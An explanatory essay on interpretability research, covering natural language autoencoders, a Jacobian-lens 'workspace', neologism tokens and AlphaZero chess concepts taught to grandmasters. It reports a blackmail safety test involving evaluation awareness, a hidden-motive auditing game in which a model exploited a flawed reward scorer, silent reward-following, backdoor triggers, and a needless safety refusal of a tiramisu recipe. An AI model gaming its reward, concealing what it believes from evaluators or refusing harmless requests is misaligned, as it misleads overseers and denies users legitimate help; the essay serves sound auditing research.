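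A collection of such descriptions could still be merely a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions show what an activation contains at one point, not which algorithm the model uses. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some evidence that the translation preserves relations between items as well as the items themselves, based on tests with word analogies of the form "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy".

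### A scenario that seemed constructed

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. But a description of one of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

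Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. Another model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a set of 186.

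As a check, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares tests with ordinary use. The method found awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. This comparison matters because the 50-token rule magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly accepted one description in 200, the rule would flag about 22% of responses.

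The researchers also changed the activations directly. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched prompt, then added it to the model's activations while the model did six evaluations. Measured awareness rose on all six, and fell when they subtracted the difference. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

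The evidence isn't circular, because any of these predictions could have failed. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same ways. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing a stilted, exam-like prompt from a real customer with a natural-sounding prompt that openly announces a test. If the descriptions mention a test only for the customer's prompt, they are tracking style.

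The suspicion could also have come from the verbaliser, which is a capable language model. Someone who read only the story about Kyle might well find it contrived. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Their experiment with added activations is the best evidence that it is reading the activation, since the evaluation prompts stayed the same.

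The method also missed suspicions that the model had written down. In the blackmail test, these appeared more often in the model's response than in the descriptions. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion left it out. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

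### Could the words be a private code?

Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, training could give words meanings that differ from their usual ones. Suppose the verbaliser mentioned Vienna whenever a text was about tax, and the reconstructor learned to treat "Vienna" as a sign of tax. The reconstructed activation could match the original very closely, but the description would mislead a person reading it. A good match therefore shows that the text carries information about the activation, but doesn't show that the words have their usual meanings.

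Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the descriptions by changing them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a separate model rewrite the descriptions from one publicly released autoencoder. The rewriting added an error equal to only 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation.

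These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording or word order. They could miss the Vienna code, because a French translator would write "Vienne" and the reconstructor might still decode it as tax. A reader who hasn't trained with the verbaliser is a better check, because they know only the ordinary meaning of "Vienna".

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on activations from the open model Qwen3-8B as it read ordinary web text. They then used the autoencoders to describe its activations on blog posts, old books and English essays by people with various first languages. They gave these descriptions to models that had not trained with the verbaliser and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's first language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, an ordinary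 copy of Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text. At least some of the words in the descriptions therefore mean to an outside reader what they should.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the words by intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's real activation:

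new activation = original + strength × (rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text)

With a large enough multiple, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". If "rabbit" had been a code word for something else, we would have no reason to expect "mouse" to become a common ending.

The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

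Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

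Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might have worked like a new instruction, in which case it wouldn't show that the original activation was a belief. The behaviour also depended on details of the prompt and sampling settings, and didn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public service. Still, the experiment is good evidence against a private code for "reward" and "penalty", because the change in behaviour fits what those words mean in English.

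### Picking out an activation or describing it

A description can be false even if every word in it has its ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that makes two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the activation, so replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly affect the score.

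Denamganaï tested a simpler version of this problem, using claims that anyone could check against the conversation. The reconstructor turned pairs of descriptions into activations, and the test measured which one was closer to the real activation. The real activation's own description came closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

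The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test also treated the verbaliser's description as true. If the original claim was made up, replacing it with another made-up claim made the description no worse, which would push the result towards 50%. Even so, the reconstructor distinguished between activations far better than it detected false details.

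Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar weakness when they deleted individual claims. Deleting true claims worsened the match more than deleting false ones did, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that claims help the reconstructor by being close in meaning to the real subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. If the real subject were coffee, a text about tea would then help the reconstructor more than a text about football, although both would be wrong.

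### Invented details

The verbaliser often invents details. One description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly identified the Korean language programme and the aim of raising awareness, but it mentioned Berkeley and Loyola instead of Cornell.

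As is typical, the theme in these examples is right and the details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They recommend looking for themes and repeated claims, then checking important findings by another method. Repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations can be similar and the same verbaliser describes them all.

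The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding claims that another model could verify against the text and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The description of the Korean notice became "academic event or presentation announcement", which is true but much less useful. Doing it only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

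They also found that after early training, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. The verbaliser can improve reconstruction without explaining anything by quoting the input. When Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one, its longest quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, instead of a description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full method.

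Checking against the text can catch errors such as a white jacket or the wrong university, but not an invented motive, because the motive isn't in the text. We can't assume the measured error rate applies to claims about motives, because we don't know whether they are more or less accurate than claims about the text.

### More than the prompt reveals

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their method with several earlier ones that also used language models to describe activations. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed, a researcher inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue. For example, the prompt might ask for a definition of X, with the activation in place of X. Patchscopes needs no extra training.

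LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation and train a second model to answer questions about what the first was doing. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to recover text from activations.

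A question can give away the answer, which makes an oracle's reply harder to trust. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because it receives no question. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, although nobody had asked about languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

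Both kinds of method could still be describing the prompt rather than the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by checking whether a language model could answer the same questions from the prompt alone. On some tasks it could, and the activations added nothing, so a high score on those tasks is not evidence that a method has revealed anything private to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track progress during training.

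A better test uses information that isn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes experiments with models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same model, each with its own secret word, received the same text. The verbaliser had been trained only on the original model, yet it gave a different answer for each version. If it had only been reading back the prompt, it would have given the same answer each time.

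Anthropic's larger test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. The model had learned that the system scoring its answers had flaws, and it exploited them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an autoencoder.

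This is useful to an auditor, but it is a less clear test of whether the descriptions reflect the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already contained information about that motive. It could have mentioned the flaws from memory instead of finding them in the activation. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary version of Haiku would help to distinguish these two explanations. If it mentioned the flaws just as often, the descriptions would still expose the motive but would be weak evidence of what the activation contained.

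Bazzani and Mossing's results also depend on which model reads the prompt. Qwen3-8B got more information from their descriptions than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained information that a more capable reader could use. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. An explanation of behaviour should help with such predictions.

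### What a model is ready to put into words

Any method that produces sentences will do badly on information that can't be expressed well in words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried to identify the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words.

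Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts.

Averaging across texts separates a direction's general effect from effects that depend on context. In an invented example, a small push along one direction raises the score for the word "France" by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 in three texts. The average is 0.8, so the direction generally prepares the model to mention France. A push along another direction raises the score by 2.4 in one text and lowers it by 1.2 in each of the other two. The average is zero, so the large effect in the first text depends on the context.

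The researchers use the term "J-space" for the representations that the lens picks out. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They helped develop the neuroscientific theory that inspired the work. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain for reporting and reasoning.

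Citing the J-space as evidence that a model's activations can be put into words would be circular, because the lens selects representations for their effect on words. But Anthropic reports that the model also uses these representations for other things. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The lens's method of selecting representations did not guarantee this result.

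Speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar mostly lie outside the J-space, so what a model is ready to say covers only part of what it is doing. We can describe some of the rest from the outside, just as a linguist can describe rules that speakers follow but can't state.

Rewarding a close match may also favour large patterns over important ones. Anthropic reports that the J-space's patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, despite their importance for reasoning. Suppose an activation has a part of length 10 for grammar and style, and a part of length 2, at right angles to the first, for "France". A reconstruction that left out France would miss only 4/(100 + 4), or about 4%, of the activation's squared length. A verbaliser could therefore score well while leaving out what an auditor most needed to know.

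## New words for machine concepts: invented tokens and AlphaZero's chess

A natural language autoencoder can use only words that English already has. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this is a serious limit, because people coin words for the distinctions they find useful, and a neural network may rely on different distinctions. They want researchers to coin words for machine concepts and to teach machines new words for human concepts.

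Their best-known example comes from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. It may have recognised some general pattern on the board that people had no concept for, though nobody has worked out what that pattern was.

Hewitt and colleagues expect a machine concept to differ from the human one even when the human word seems to fit. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied. This is a milder version of McDermott's advice to call a routine G0034. The new name still suggests sentiment, so it only helps if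 researchers then look for the differences.

### What makes a new word useful

A useful word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and that a word as broad as "thing" gives a listener very little information. A useful word also combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The concept it names should be just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it with help. This condition comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of education.

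A word could meet all these conditions without correctly describing anything inside the network. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and propose judging a new word by what people can do with it. Suppose a model's concept of a good answer matches ours except that it gives extra weight to length. With a word for that concept, we could ask for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short, then check whether we like it.

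They also address the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, replying that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to move further from them. The evidence on convergence described earlier doesn't settle this, since it mostly concerns agreement between networks. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm.

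The hardest objection is that people must explain a new word using old ones, so the word is unnecessary if they succeed and only a tag like G0412 if they fail. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may exist for any concept, but say that we couldn't talk or think efficiently if we had to repeat the definition of "house" every time we mentioned one. This explains why a short word is useful when a definition exists, but not when nobody can write one. The better answer to that case is that people learn many words, such as "red", from examples instead of definitions. A study of chess grandmasters has begun to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts this way.

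### Adding one token to a frozen model

*Neologism learning* adds a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. All other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new token.

To train the embedding, researchers add a request such as "Give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in the gap. They pair each question with one answer that has the property they want and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the embedding to make the model more likely to give the first kind of answer.

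Hewitt and colleagues first tried this on versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google. When they asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always picked 5 or 7. With 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Using a token trained to mean "give a different answer from the previous one" greatly improved the model's chances.

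They also trained a token to represent quality as Gemma rates it, using answers that Gemma had rated highly or poorly. When they used the token to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma's ratings of the results averaged 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, the average was 3.2, although the training examples had never included "not". In one case, Gemma responded to the second request by refusing on safety grounds to give a recipe for tiramisu. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest, so the token had revealed something about how Gemma rates answers.

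### Asking the model what the token means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained tokens for seven simple properties and then prompted Gemma-3-4B-IT to explain what each one meant. The training included examples of the answers but no descriptions of them. Gemma's explanation of the token for wrong answers was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

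A model can make up a plausible definition, so Hewitt and colleagues put the definition in the token's place and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the replacement closes:

(result − ordinary answers)/(training examples − ordinary answers)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence token averaged 1.2. A description that led to answers of 22 sentences would score (22 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9), or about 50%. The table gives the scores on 100 questions that the researchers hadn't used for training. A score above 100% means the property was stronger than in the training examples.

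| Property of the answers | New token | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These descriptions could have failed, and the one for frequent use of "like" mostly did. But the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem that Gemma can explain its own tokens, because Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, helped write the long descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each token, then answered nearly the same questions without the token, and Gemini summarised both sets of answers as an instruction.

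The questions also contained the request that triggers the token's behaviour. If the token makes Gemma's answers short, its answers about the token will probably be short too, and Gemini could notice this regardless of their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with "like". They could check by giving Gemini answers about unrelated subjects that Gemma wrote while influenced by the token. If Gemini's instructions worked just as well, Gemma's explanations would have added nothing.

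A high score also doesn't mean the description is accurate. The description for wrong answers included an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply is certainly wrong, which helps explain the score of 127%. But it differs from a fluent answer that gets a fact wrong, and a test that measured only wrongness couldn't distinguish the two.

### The case of "lack"

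According to Hewitt's post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the idea for this test came when Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence token. The researchers at first took this as a failure, but then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap.

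Hewitt and colleagues found that "lack" had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, cutting the median response length from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms* because people see them as unrelated, but they have the expected effect on a model. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25% of that gap. Since both models come from Google, the effect of "lack" on Gemini doesn't show that models in general share this use of the word.

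We would need to try many unrelated words in the same request to tell how unusual "lack" is. Some words unrelated to brevity shorten Gemma's answers. The researchers started the token for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", which they had chosen as a neutral word, but asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap by itself. However, "record" closed none of the gap for single sentences, so the form of the request can't explain everything.

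The starting word seems to explain some of the other synonyms. The "like" token started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These closed at most 5% of the gap, so the substitution test correctly rejected them. Anyone using the method on a concept without a known meaning should therefore train several tokens from different starting words and trust only the descriptions that recur.

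Known meanings have helped so far because researchers could use them to check the answers. But Hewitt and colleagues produced most of their training examples by giving another model an English instruction, so these concepts had English descriptions from the start. The closest to a machine concept was a token for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English can define this property, but a writer who knew the definition still wouldn't know how to write such an answer.

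With this token, 66.7% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples. The tokens also did better than examples when the researchers asked for answers that were short, probable and contained more numbers, all at once, with a combined score of 0.48 against 0.39. A model can evidently learn to use a concept that people would struggle to follow as an instruction.

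None of these tokens labels an internal feature. A token's embedding is an input, and the network could produce the same behaviour from it through different internal computations. To connect a token with a feature, a researcher would have to find a direction in the network's activations whose value rises when the token is present, then check whether suppressing that direction removes the token's effect.

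### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The search for machine concepts inside a network has gone furthest in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* whether it had nevertheless arrived at human chess concepts.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used simple formulas for concepts such as king safety, the total value of the pieces and whether a player still has both bishops. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote over 100 others. They then trained linear probes to predict each formula's value from AlphaZero's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for saved copies of the network from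 different stages of training.

For many concepts, the probes did badly on the untrained network and improved rapidly after about 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's assessment of a position, and the values ended up close to those beginners learn. AlphaZero wasn't trained on these concepts, and the untrained copy served as a null model, so this is good evidence that it arrived at something close to them.

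The method is still circular in vocabulary, like the Othello probes. The probes' accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or using concepts that weren't on the list. When McGrath and colleagues used an algorithm to find patterns in those layers without labels, they couldn't explain most of what it found. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

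### Extracting concepts without names

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it rated highest with several it rated lower.

They assumed that AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it had more of some concept, and that a single direction in the network represents that concept. They therefore looked for a direction v that satisfies

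v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation, and the dot means taking the weighted sum that gives the direction's value. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) in the worse one. The first neuron alone satisfies the condition, since 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The second doesn't, because 2 is less than 3. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

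They also preferred directions that use few neurons. But one of the layers they studied has 16,384 neurons, so many directions could satisfy a short list of conditions by chance. Before looking for new concepts, they tested the method on known ones. Pushing the activations along a direction for a known strategic theme helped AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, as long as the direction had also done well on new positions.

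Two filters removed most of the new candidates. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, describes the first as a test of whether a concept can be taught. The researchers found positions that exemplify the concept, then picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which suggests that they have something in common. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

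The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They found the main directions of variation in each set and measured how well a candidate could be rebuilt from them. They kept the candidate only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it better, however many were used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

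This is a reasonable way to find plans that people seldom play, but it can't show that people don't know them. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that any description in ordinary language will make it sound familiar.

### Teaching four grandmasters

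The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the positions to the first or last stage and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They never gave the players a label for any concept.

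| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the sample is small. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If we ignore the ties and assume that improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

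Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. The change for each concept is a whole number of puzzles, and no set of 13 changes that fits the published counts could give a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than about 7 as the reported figures imply. This is still suggestive, but the 13 concepts were shared among only four people, so the changes aren't fully independent.

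A bigger problem is that after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to a dozen or more puzzles, a player might learn to look for strange moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible because they look for unusual moves anyway. Kramnik had also already studied AlphaZero's games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. A larger study could teach each player half of the concepts and test them on all of them. If they improved just as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style.

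The scores could also understate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues found that in the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which counted as a mistake.

### A concept taught by example

For one concept, a grandmaster went from none of four correct to two of four. In one of the first positions, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, and in one continuation White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. In another position, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king, a push players normally avoid.

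It isn't obvious what these plans have in common. Schut and colleagues say the concept seems to involve using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit a large share of good chess moves, so it is too broad as a label, like "V-shape" for the image neuron. They also compared the concept's direction with those for known concepts and found that it was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

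The student networks provide better evidence that the positions belong together, because their improvement didn't depend on anyone's description. The method avoids circularity in vocabulary because the researchers didn't need a name for a concept to find, teach or test it. They still decided that a concept must be a single direction that uses few neurons, so they might have missed concepts that don't fit that definition.

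Teaching by example raises the problem of Quine's linguist again, because the same few positions fit many concepts. One player might learn to provoke weaknesses near the king while another learns to delay obvious moves, and both might choose AlphaZero's move in the next puzzle. We could find out what each player had learned only by testing them on positions where these ideas lead to different moves.

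The grandmasters explained AlphaZero's plans in familiar terms. After seeing the bishop manoeuvre, one said that the advanced pawn "serves as a hook" for an attack by White's own pawns. They were combining old concepts in a new way, which adds to the human vocabulary while still drawing on it. If such plans became common, players would probably give them short, reusable names, as they have with forks and pins. People could learn a name from examples even if nobody could define it well. Researchers could then test the name as a label for AlphaZero's direction by asking players who had learned it to predict the direction's value in new positions. The test would include positions where "gaining space" would lead to a different prediction.
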